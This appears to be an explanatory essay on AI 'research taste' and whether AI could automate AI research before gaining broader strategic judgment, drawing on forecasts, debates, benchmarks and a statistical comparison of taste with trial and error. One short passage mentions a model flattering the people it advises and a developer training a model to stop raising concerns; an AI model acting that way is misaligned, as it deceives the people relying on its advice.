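# Research taste and whether AI can automate research without gaining broader judgment

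## What research taste is and why the order of AI skills matters

Research taste is the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and of what to conclude from the results. People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether a company could hand its AI research to AI systems that lack this judgment. One camp thinks the research would stall, and that an AI with enough taste to prevent this would also judge other matters well, such as what a government should do about AI. If that camp is right, research automation, meaning AI that does AI research with little or no human work, cannot come long before AI that gives good advice on wider decisions. The other camp replies that huge numbers of cheap, fast experiments might replace taste, or that taste might matter a great deal in research but be of little use elsewhere.

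### One project from question to conclusion

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, divides AI research into two abilities. Implementation is writing code, debugging it and running experiments that someone has already chosen. Research taste is choosing which experiments to run before anyone knows how they will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn also published a sample project that illustrates the difference.

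The aim is to train a small language model that works in nine languages. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads) and must choose up to 500 million of them for training. The pool includes news articles, encyclopedia entries, cookie notices, spam and nearly empty pages. It has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. The score is the model's average error when it predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. All the experiments together must fit into 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip that AI labs use for training.

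Problem selection is the part of research taste used to decide which problems are worth working on. In the sample project, Jaffe and Sherburn decided that this question deserved 40 hours when they wrote the task. A researcher at an AI company would have had to weigh it against other projects, such as a new model architecture or a better way of fine-tuning, with no reliable way to know in advance which would produce the best results.

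Once researchers have chosen a problem, they need experimental taste, which is the skill of designing experiments on it and interpreting them. The first experiment in the sample project provides a baseline for judging later ideas, and isn't expected to produce a good model. The researcher asks for a model trained on equal shares of the nine languages, about 55.5 million tokens each, with no filtering. Zulu and Basque don't have that much text, so their pages are repeated to fill their shares, with the Zulu pages used between four and five times. The researcher also asks for the error in each language separately, since an average could hide very poor results in Zulu.

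Implementation comes next. In the benchmark, a second AI system, the Coder, takes the written description, writes the program that assembles the training text, starts the training run and reports back. Before the Coder sees a description, an automated monitor checks that it leaves no research decisions open. This is a useful test of where implementation begins, because the researcher hasn't finished designing an experiment if the programmer still has to work out what it is for.

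Suppose the report shows that the model does badly on Zulu. The model may have memorized the repeated pages, or the Zulu pages may have been mostly junk. Testing the first explanation takes a run with fewer repeats, and testing the second takes a run with a stricter filter. Each run uses some of the 40 hours. If the researcher tries the filter and the score improves slightly, the improvement could be luck. Training again on the same documents in a different order would show how far the score moves by chance, but that takes another run. Deciding whether the extra run is worth the time requires experimental taste, and so does deciding whether to cancel a run halfway through because its error curve looks wrong.

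The last step in the sample project is to draw a conclusion. The project's model is tiny, with about 33.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the researcher has to judge whether the same recipe for choosing text would help a model thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, gives a very similar decision, whether to scale up a training recipe, as an example of a task that needs taste. Epoch split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times, and it divided the taste-heavy tasks especially finely because people disagree about them. The scaling decision is partly a matter of experimental taste, because it depends on interpreting the evidence so far, and partly one of problem selection, because the computing power could be used for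 something else.

### How people acquire taste

Researchers develop taste mostly through practice, though talent surely plays some part. They explain this to newcomers by comparing it to training a neural network. A new researcher starts with poor instincts and learns from each decision whose outcome becomes clear, much as a network starts with poor settings and improves as examples correct it.

Problem selection is hard to learn because researchers see so few examples. A researcher may know within a couple of days whether an experiment was sensible, but may wait months or years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice. Even then, a failure is hard to interpret, because the idea may have been bad, the code may have had a bug, or the team may have given up too early. A researcher who does two experiments a week and two projects a year gets about a hundred lessons a year in experimental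 taste but only two in problem selection.

A student can learn more from the same data by guessing what a mentor will advise before asking, then studying the cases where the guess was wrong. The mentor's answer stands in for an outcome that would take half a year to arrive. Readers can do the same with papers by predicting the result before they reach it, though published work is a skewed sample because it seldom includes failed projects. Some of taste is ordinary knowledge that a textbook can teach, such as how a model works inside and which techniques people have already tried. A sense that some odd result deserves a week's attention is much harder to teach. Because AI changes so quickly, an instinct that served a researcher well on the models of a few years ago may also mislead them on today's.

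AI developers face a similar shortage. Reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the attempts. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. This is problem selection, the skill that takes people longest to learn.

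### What makes work hard to verify

Work is hard to verify when nobody can check its quality quickly, cheaply and reliably. A program that sorts names alphabetically is easy to verify. The programmer runs it on some jumbled lists and compares the output with the right answer, which takes a second, costs almost nothing and gives the same result to anyone who repeats it. Tests can miss a bug, but the programmer can always write another.

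When a change to the training recipe improves a small model, the improvement is almost as easy to check on that model as the sorting program. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their benchmark so that scoring usually takes under ten minutes and involves little random noise, and they say that one H100 is far below the scale of leading AI development. On a large model, the same change may do nothing or do harm. The only sure test is to train the large model with and without the change, which is slow and so expensive that a company can do it for very few changes. Much of the value of experimental taste is therefore in guessing which small-model results will hold up on large models.

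A policy recommendation is even harder to evaluate. Suppose a government follows an adviser's recommendation to require licenses for training the most powerful AI models, and five years later there has been no disaster. It's hard to tell whether the licenses prevented one, because there is no identical country without licenses to compare against, and the government will have changed other rules in the meantime. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether slower progress was an acceptable tradeoff, and a larger budget wouldn't settle that. Strategic judgment is skill at making decisions like this, where the stakes are high and feedback is slow or unclear. Setting a company's direction also requires it.

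Some research falls on the same side of this divide as strategy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pointed out in 2026 that progress on many AI safety questions cannot earn a verifiable reward, the kind of automatic score that reinforcement learning relies on. Examples include forecasting the risks of AI systems that nobody has built yet and detecting when a model is deceptive, which requires a researcher to first say correctly what the model believes and intends. These problems are about as hard to check as the licensing advice. Problem selection in general also has slow and unclear feedback, which makes it more like strategic judgment than like experimental taste on a well-defined task. People who expect research automation to bring wider judgment with it rely partly on that resemblance.

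### What depends on the order

The milestone most often discussed is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had earlier defined it as an AI that matches the best human AI researcher at that person's job, works faster, and costs so little that a company can run many copies.

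The 2026 wording leaves more room for skeptics of taste. The older wording requires AI to do the best researcher's job, which would seem to include choosing problems as well as that person does. Under the 2026 wording, a company might prefer the AI because it tries ten thousand mediocre ideas while the human team tries twenty good ones. Neither wording requires any skill outside AI research. Lifland and colleagues have a separate milestone for broader skills, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

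Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that the broader kind of AI will arrive before 2028. The gap between the two might last a few months or much longer. During it, people would face difficult decisions about whether the company should let the AI researcher build its own successor, whether the whole industry should pause, and how much the company should sacrifice to keep rivals from stealing the model. Lifland and colleagues have firm views on these questions, and favor a pause or a much slower pace. But each question requires strategic judgment, and the best AI available during the gap would be superb at research and perhaps no better than a well-read human at advising on such decisions.

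The situation is much easier if good advice comes first, or at the same time. Some people who work on AI strategy, the study of how societies should handle advanced AI, have built a plan around this hope. They argue that there are far more open questions than people to work on them, and that AI will at some point multiply the capacity for such work, perhaps a hundredfold. Work done today on a question that can wait will then have added very little. So they think people should concentrate on questions they must settle before the help arrives, such as which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of society's work, and which kinds of work to automate early. Questions like how to divide up distant galaxies can be left for later, which is informally called punting. Advocates of the plan would still spend a little effort on the postponed questions as insurance, and they admit that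 nobody knows the order in which AI abilities will arrive. If skill at strategy comes late, a great deal could happen before the help arrives.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with much of this in an exchange of comments, but thought the conclusion too strong. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI will later do over a hundred times as much work on a topic, making today's contribution nearly worthless, and that otherwise no more work gets done. Then an hour of work today keeps about 1 − *p* of its value. A common assumption is that the value of another hour of research is inversely proportional to *W*, the total work already done. Under that assumption, a planner dividing effort among equally important topics should make (1 − *p*)/*W* the same for all of them, so *W* should be proportional to 1 − *p*. A topic with a 50 percent chance of that later AI work deserves half as much work as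 a topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90 percent chance deserves a tenth, which is still much more than a token effort.

Ord also thought it hard to be more than 90 percent sure of the rescue on any key question, for several reasons. Outsiders may not have access to the best systems. The analysis may be needed early, because people take time to get used to an idea. And AI's engineering abilities may take off substantially before its conceptual and philosophical ones.

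The reply defended higher confidence, at least for some questions. It argued that tools that improve strategic understanding are obvious to build and many people will want them, so they will probably be in use before the most drastic changes arrive. By comparison, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be far more able to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the industrial revolution came about two centuries before the moon landing, while the forecast for 2027 leaves months. Good strategic advice may also be of limited use at first because it is hard to verify, and officials who can't tell wise advice from advice that is merely fluent may sensibly hesitate to follow either.

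Ord's last reason, uneven development, holds only if an AI can become a superhuman researcher while its judgment about everything else stays mediocre. Some people think this is close to impossible.

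## The case that AI cannot automate research without gaining broader judgment

People who think a superhuman researcher could not have mediocre judgment about everything else rely on an argument with three premises:

1. AI cannot fully automate AI research without research taste.
2. Research taste is judgment about work that is hard to verify.
3. Whatever gives an AI that judgment in research also gives it similar judgment in other fields.

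If all of this is true, AI cannot automate research long before it gains strategic judgment. An AI good enough to replace a company's researchers will also be good at strategy, or nearly so.

The argument seems to have no single author, and people who defend one of its premises are easier to find than people who defend all three. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in January 2025 that research depends on taste, and doubted that AI would automate it soon. Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027 and the 2026 forecast, argued the same year that research taste carries over to other fields, but he expected much faster progress and thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for AI to outdo the best human programmers. They can agree on so much and still make such different forecasts because the argument concerns only the order in which AI gains abilities, not when it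 gains them.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett come closest to stating the whole case, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that once AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. For example, they looked at 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's work and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight require abilities such as handling toxic materials, operating laboratory equipment and coordinating with other people. An AI with all those abilities could do much routine work too.

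The example suits medicine better than AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Erdil and Barnett also emphasize the ability to act independently and keep track of long projects, and say little about taste. They expect AI to take over jobs like selling houses first, and an AI could be very good at those jobs and still give poor advice on an arms treaty. Any conclusion about judgment has to rely on people who discuss taste directly.

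### Why research might stall without taste

Ruthenis was responding to a prediction that AI could soon make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Ruthenis thought their productivity would at most double.

Ruthenis thinks progress comes mainly from picking the right technique and applying it to a big enough model. A wrong choice ruins a training run, which can cost millions of dollars and use computing power the company needed for something else. Small experiments are a poor guide to what works on large models, and can even lead researchers to reject techniques that work only on large models, so running ten times as many would produce much less than ten times the progress.

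A trick that works at scale must also work with the rest of the model. Suppose trick A needs the model to store its intermediate results in one format, but the company already uses trick B, which saves a lot of time by storing them in another. Someone has to drop one of the tricks or find a clever way around the conflict. A leading model contains many dependencies like this, and Ruthenis believed that only senior researchers know the whole system well enough to deal with them.

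Ruthenis also argued that if a shortage of competent engineers were holding AI companies back, they would already have hired more, since they have vast amounts of money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took the other side, replied that no company can hire engineers who are nearly free and work ten times faster, and that AI with those advantages might achieve a lot without much taste.

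According to Ruthenis, AI would not change the choice of which approaches to back. Somebody had to pick the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from many other ideas and commit to it. The pace of such decisions depends partly on how fast senior researchers think and talk to one another, how soon major experiments finish, and how good the untested ideas are. Ruthenis expected AI to shorten the wait for results a little but not to help with the other factors.

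This reasoning resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a system gains when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job gets done 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. If decisions that need taste take up a tenth of a team's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the team works about 5.3 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the team could work at most ten times faster. Ruthenis's limit of two would mean that half the time is spent on decisions and on experiments that AI cannot speed up.

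How researchers divide their time is a crude measure of how much taste matters, because better choices make each experiment more informative. The AI 2027 forecasters imagined an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but is worse than people at implementing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, choosing experiments faster can at best double the pace, but choosing better ones could more than double it. Conversely, Steve Newman, who wrote *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), argued that many very fast AIs might not be very useful if they choose experiments badly.

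Ruthenis then went further, expecting that an AI that could reliably pick out the best research ideas would already be AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can), and that nobody would need human thinking any more. This expectation rests on Ruthenis's view that a model matches each problem to the nearest template it learned in training and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a new picture of the problem and keep correcting it. If this one weakness explains why models are unoriginal, unreliable and bad at unfamiliar problems, an AI that overcame it would improve in all three respects.

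Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, doubted that models had stood still, because steady improvement from far below human level would look like no progress until AI came close to it. He asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, and Ruthenis proposed a test. With hardly any more human supervision, an AI should be able to solve harder and harder research problems as it spends longer on one continuous line of thought, and the difficulty should grow much faster than it does with extra separate attempts. This is a good way to tell taste from brute force, since an AI that gains mainly from extra attempts is just getting more chances to be lucky.

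The premise can also be made true by definition. Newman had assumed that a superhuman AI researcher only needs to excel at what people with that job title do. Greenblatt replied that the AI 2027 milestones refer to whichever ability would otherwise limit the work, so an AI with poor taste hasn't reached the milestone, however well it codes. That settles the question for anyone who uses the AI 2027 definition. But as Newman noted, a stricter milestone should take longer to reach. The definition also doesn't help us estimate how much an AI that falls short of it could do.

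The evidence from 2026 fits the premise fairly well. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research, reports that an agent able to carry out a project can't necessarily predict which training methods will improve a model. Human researchers still save money by ruling out bad ideas before much is spent on them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, cite Anthropic's account of its own work, in which Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's merged code by May 2026 while humans still had to choose which problems mattered. This evidence shows only that judgment lags behind the rest of the job, and it might be a permanent obstacle or just the part that AI reaches last.

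### Why taste is hard to teach

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) explains the lag with five factors that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how soon feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on. Implementing a method from a paper does well on these measures, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work in alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) within a year. Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing does badly on them. Africa put it in the same category as strategic judgment and suspected AI would take over that category last.

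Shared errors in human judgment may be a worse problem than slow feedback. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists steering research among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, meaning that people tend to make the same mistakes. If reviewers consistently prefer proposals that promise a clean result to proposals on messier, more important problems, an AI trained on their ratings will learn this bias along with their good sense, and more ratings won't remove it. Researchers at Anthropic chose assessing research proposals as a hard-to-verify skill worth measuring because some proposals are often much more important or tractable than others.

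Better ways of checking would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues ranked the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and found that systems improve more when the signal is stronger. But someone has to decide what deserves checking. Even with a perfect test of whether a new training method works, a company would still have to decide whether to spend the year on training methods or on safety.

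These points apply much more to problem selection than to experimental taste, where feedback comes quickly and companies can generate it in bulk. If experimental taste were enough to automate research, developers might never need to figure out how to teach judgment from slow and unclear feedback.

In a comment that Newman quoted in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Lifland argued that even work with a checkable result can be hard to automate when it takes months. Tests at the end of a six-month software project will show whether the program works, but nothing in the second week shows whether the team chose a sensible overall design. An AI that can handle the whole project has learned to make some decisions without quick feedback, so Lifland expected AI to master coding not long before vaguer skills.

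### Why judgment might carry over

Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, disagrees with people who assume that AI will keep improving at coding and research but never learn strategic planning. In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), Dickens writes that AI first produced working code in 2021, and then only in short snippets that people had to check. It has written code on its own only since 2025. In mathematics, AI went in one year from helping with homework to settling century-old conjectures every week, mostly by finding counterexamples. Dickens argues that anyone who extrapolates from this progress should expect AI to learn things it now does badly, including strategy.

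In January 2025, Ruthenis said that language models had not produced a single innovation and had barely improved in this respect since GPT-3, a model from 2020. The same record makes that part of Ruthenis's case hard to maintain. Later in 2025, however, Ruthenis argued in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* that AI could automate formal mathematics without having new ideas, by drawing on an enormous stock of known results. The points about scale and about fitting tricks together don't depend on whether AI is original.

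However, Dickens's essay doesn't give the argument enough support, because Dickens declines to predict the order in which AI will gain skills. The essay is largely a history of skills that AI gained years apart, with working code well ahead of original mathematics. Dickens also expects AI's skill at developing better AI to lead to AGI, so research skill would come first, at least for a while. In a companion essay, *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens writes that AGI will replace human judgment in every domain. That is roughly true by definition, and it leaves open whether automating research requires AGI.

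Lifland and Greenblatt defended this view more directly in their replies to Newman, who expected some activities to resist automation long after AI had mastered others. Lifland argued that research taste is the key skill and is relatively domain-general, though expertise helps. To outperform everyone on long projects in many situations, an AI would need skills such as planning and noticing that an approach has failed, which are useful almost anywhere. An AI that learns from very few examples could also pick up whatever knowledge it lacked. Greenblatt agreed and expected full automation to arrive at around the same time everywhere except in vision and physical tasks.

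The AI 2027 forecasters roughly estimated that humans without AI help would need about 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research to one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. About a third of that time was for the step from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. They also assumed that AI would speed up the work by a factor of 250 at the start of this period and 2,000 at the end, which would shrink the 95 years to between two and a half weeks and four and a half months. The result depends heavily on a guess that research skills transfer, and Lifland admitted that the team hadn't got around to justifying this step thoroughly.

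Other experts are divided. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would fall far short without costly efforts to gather data in each new field. AI companies are well placed to collect data on their own research, but not on how other industries work. Much of the disagreement was about how many examples an AI would need to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether it could avoid slow trial and error in the real world.

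### How tight the link might be

Some people who say that research skill brings wider judgment mean that taste and strategic judgment are the same skill applied to different material. Ruthenis's theory about templates implies something like this, and Lifland's remark that taste is relatively domain-general suggests it too. A researcher choosing a problem and a minister choosing between policies both have to guess which of many uncertain efforts will succeed and decide when to give up on one. If taste and strategic judgment are one skill, an AI that learned taste only from research would also give better policy advice, and a company couldn't build an AI that had one without the other.

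Alternatively, the skills may be distinct but have a common cause. Larger models trained on more varied text are better at most things, so taste and strategic judgment improve together. One commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, for example, expected models' skill at strategy to largely track their general capabilities.

Such a link lasts only as long as developers keep improving models in general ways. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka writes that from 2019 to 2023, developers trained on broad internet data and AI improved across the board without anyone aiming for it. Since then, they have relied more on carefully chosen data and practice environments that teach particular skills. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the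 most talented people will be working on skills that speed up research.

The weakest claim is that AI can speed up research without gaining broader judgment, but only up to a limit. Newman imagines 200 activities in AI research, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and no better at the last ten, those ten still account for at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt objected that an AI merely as good as people at the last ten would still do them much faster, so the limit applies only to activities at which AI isn't competent at all. Even if strategic judgment were one of them, a limit of 100 would do little to reassure a government, since a company working at that speed would do ten years of research in about five weeks.

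### Where the argument can fail

Even if research requires taste, and taste is hard to verify, an AI might learn research taste without gaining judgment in other areas. Two kinds of work that are hard to verify both lack good feedback, but they don't necessarily use the same ability. Suppose a company has records of 50,000 proposed changes to its training recipe, with notes on which ones later helped a large model. Each note took a lot of time and money to obtain. An AI trained on these records might learn to predict better than any human researcher which changes will work at scale, but the records wouldn't help it predict whether a rival government will honor an agreement.

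Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that people can have good research judgment without good strategic judgment. In the discussion of *6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, one commenter suggested that reinforcement learning on large codebases already teaches much of the high-level strategy that coding needs, without separate training in strategy. A defender of the argument could reply that a company that could teach AI taste from scarce feedback would use the same method to teach strategy. The company might do so, but it would need records of strategic decisions with known results, and there are far fewer of those than records of experiments.

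A model with good judgment may also give bad advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a developer might train a model to stop raising concerns about AI development, and how a model might flatter the people it advises. Either problem would do the most damage on the question of whether to slow AI down, where the developer has the most to lose from an honest answer.

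The argument also covers only full automation, and a company can get much of the benefit with less. Suppose twenty senior researchers choose the problems and interpret the results while AI does everything else. If their decisions make up a tenth of the work, research could go up to ten times faster under Amdahl's law, even if the AI has no taste. Governments would then have as little as a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance, with no better AI advice than before. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended research on their own, but adds that automating AI development may not require this.

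Even full automation may be possible without taste. Ruthenis later described a "sleepwalking Singularity," in which language models never become generally intelligent but automate research on language models anyway. Most of that research has a clear measure of success, such as whether a model's error fell or its benchmark scores rose. If an AI gets stuck, an automatic check can discard the attempt and start another until one works. Alignment research would fall behind, because there is no comparable test of whether a system has good values. Ruthenis gave the more dramatic versions of this scenario only about a 5 percent chance, and gave an 80 percent chance to outcomes in which language models either fail to automate the research or lead to disappointing results.

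## The case that cheap trial and error can replace taste

In Ruthenis's sleepwalking scenario, AI automates research by discarding failed attempts until one works. If this can work, AI doesn't need research taste to automate research, and the three-premise argument fails at its first step. Greenblatt, who argued the other side in the January 2025 exchange, thought a milder version of the scenario was plausible.

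### Fast engineers with modest taste

Greenblatt gave about a 20 percent chance that by January 2027 an AI able to do the vast majority of a research engineer's job would bring the tenfold gain in researchers' productivity that Ruthenis doubted. He roughly estimated that two fifths of the progress in language models came from spending more on training, one fifth from better hardware and two fifths from better algorithms. His forecast covers only labor, but finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Ten times the labor with the same computing power would produce less than ten times the progress, and Greenblatt treated the size of that shortfall as a separate question.

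As for the labor, Greenblatt thought it could be enough for AI to do a lot of fairly banal things "extremely fast and cheap." He stressed "could" because he saw this as one of several routes. Banal work can still be hard. Greenblatt first compared the AIs to junior employees, then said they would need to be about as good as the typical engineer an AI company hires, or a bit better. But they might not need much taste, or much knowledge of the company's other work, if they had enough other advantages. They would work around the clock for almost nothing, and a company could train one AI and run as many copies as it liked.

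He also suspected that the AIs would be okay, though far from brilliant, at directing experiments. Even that would help a lot. In the nine-language project, somebody has to decide whether to cancel a run whose error curve looks wrong, and an AI with passable judgment can do that overnight without waiting for a person.

Greenblatt's main evidence was that most research labor is engineering. People with relevant experience tended to tell him that taste matters somewhat, but that plenty of researchers have it and that fast execution matters at least as much. AI companies also seemed to want good engineers about as much as they wanted research scientists. This evidence is weak because it comes from private conversations and because hiring shows only what a company is short of at the time. Once AI writes most of the code, as Claude did at Anthropic by May 2026, a company may be short of taste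 instead.

A good engineer can also make up for poor choices by using less compute for each experiment. The AI 2027 forecasters listed ways an AI that codes better than any human could do this. It could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, stop it once the result is clear, find a smaller version that answers the same question, or test several changes at once. They guessed that all this would make algorithmic progress about five times faster. They also assumed that such an AI would be at least as valuable as the median researcher even if it had less taste than three quarters of the company's researchers, because its coding would make up the difference.

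Greenblatt also estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, each working a quarter of the time and waiting for experiments the rest, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to an AI company salary. Another participant in the discussion calculated that spending the same again on chips would give each copy $8,000 a year, enough to rent one H100 for the 18 hours a day it spends waiting. The question is then whether many unreliable researchers with one chip each would achieve more per hour of chip time than a few top researchers sharing tens of thousands of chips. Greenblatt replied that a company would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AIs. That would make the copies more useful, but most of the cost of trial and error would then come from the experiments, and cheaper AI labor does little to reduce that cost.

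### The bitter lesson

The idea that computing power can replace human judgment is older than language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for seventy years. They built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, then stopped helping, and eventually a more general method that used far more computing power overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to teach computers how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

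Sutton gave as much credit to learning as to search, so his argument doesn't imply that search alone will make research taste unnecessary. The Go programs played against themselves and learned to estimate who was winning long before the end of a game, which is a lot like taste. Sutton's history is a good reason to doubt that AI needs human taste, but an AI could follow the same lesson by running many experiments and learning its own taste from them. Sutton also based the argument on computing power getting steadily cheaper. He acknowledged that human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve if computing power stayed constant, as an AI company's supply of chips nearly does over a few months.

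Chess also suits search unusually well, because a computer can try a move with very little computation and the rules determine who won. Greenblatt argued in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that AI research is closer to this than people assume. A researcher trying to halve a model's training time can see when the work is halfway done, whereas a mathematician may have no idea how close a proof is. Improvements usually add up without interfering with one another. Important ideas in AI also tend to be shallow compared with those in mathematics, so he expects progress to come mostly from hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

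The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked about ideas that nobody would find by tinkering with a small model until its error fell, such as scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Greenblatt replied that scaling laws are easy to explain and that AI probably won't lack this kind of insight. He thought AI was more likely to lack taste in the details, such as which training approaches tend to work and how to set them up. This concedes that AI needs experimental taste, but Greenblatt expects AI to learn it from small research tasks that a computer can score.

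### Taste as saved trials

The AI Futures Project included the relationship between taste and trials in an early model of how AI research might speed up. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulated company with ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. The model randomly sets how many weeks each experiment would take to design, program, run and analyze, and how much it would improve the company's algorithms. Each team can have up to three experiments running at once and has a taste score, *T*, of at least 1. When a team has room for another experiment, it draws *T* experiments at random from the pool and runs the one that offers the most improvement for the working time it needs, so a team with a score of 1 runs whatever it draws. Each completed experiment makes the algorithms more efficient, which speeds up the design, programming and analysis of later experiments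 but not the time they take to run.

This model measures taste by the number of trials it saves. A team with a taste of 10 considers ten experiments and runs one. A team with a taste of 1 could run all ten, discard any changes that did harm, and end up with at least as much improvement, but it would need ten times as much programming, computing and analysis. If AI makes programming and analysis almost free, the second team needs only more chips and more time. A later model from the same group multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company runs, so a company with half the taste can keep up by running twice as many.

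To estimate more precisely how much trial and error it takes to replace taste, suppose the quality of research ideas follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the average idea. A researcher with no taste picks ideas at random, tests each one perfectly and keeps the best. The middle column of the table gives the average quality of that best idea.

| Ideas run | Average quality of the best one | Correlation a judge needs to match it by choosing 1 of 100 unrun ideas |
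|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1 |

Now suppose a judge rates 100 ideas without running any of them and picks the favorite. The judge's taste is the correlation, *ρ*, between the ratings and the true quality, where 0 means the ratings are worthless and 1 means they are perfect. If the ratings are also in standard deviations, an idea's true quality is *ρ* times its rating, plus an error that averages zero. The highest of 100 ratings averages 2.51, so the favorite's true quality averages *ρ* × 2.51. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 gets 0.3 × 2.51 ≈ 0.75, which is worse than running three random ideas and keeping the best. At about 0.61, the judge does as well as someone who runs ten.

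Replacing excellent taste therefore takes far more trials than replacing weak taste. Trials also have diminishing returns. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds nearly one standard deviation, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.73. If extreme successes were more common, which may be more realistic for research, extra trials would be worth more, but so would good judgment.

Even weak taste is useful for choosing what to test. Suppose the judge with a correlation of 0.3 picks the ten most promising of the 100 ideas, and the researcher runs those ten. The best of them will have a quality of about 2.0 on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten random ideas. Without the judge, the researcher would need to run about 27 random ideas to do as well.

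*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such judges are. Language models saw pairs of programs that an AI agent had written for a machine learning task, and predicted which would lead to the better result. By reasoning alone, they were right 65 to 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A model that could spend five minutes on small pilot experiments was right 78.5 percent of the time, and four hours raised this only to 84 percent. Under the bell curve assumptions, a judge with correlation *ρ* ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. Reasoning alone would then correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.56, and the five-minute pilots to about 0.78. In the example above, a judge that only reasons is worth as much as running five to eight ideas, and one that runs five-minute pilots is worth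 as much as running about 25. These figures are somewhat high, because the study left out pairs with nearly equal results.

Foster and colleagues then used the judges in an agent that had a single chip for 24 hours per task. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs but had time to run only one. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, choosing at random scored 0.684, choosing by reasoning 0.711 and choosing after pilots 0.729. Trial and error did best when they ignored the extra computing time it needed, since running all 15 programs and keeping the best scored 0.748. When the time spent on tests counted, either kind of judge let the agent reach the random chooser's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24.

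### What trial and error needs

Testing many ideas can replace taste if each test uses few resources, scores are reliable, small-scale results hold at large scale, and experiments can run in parallel.

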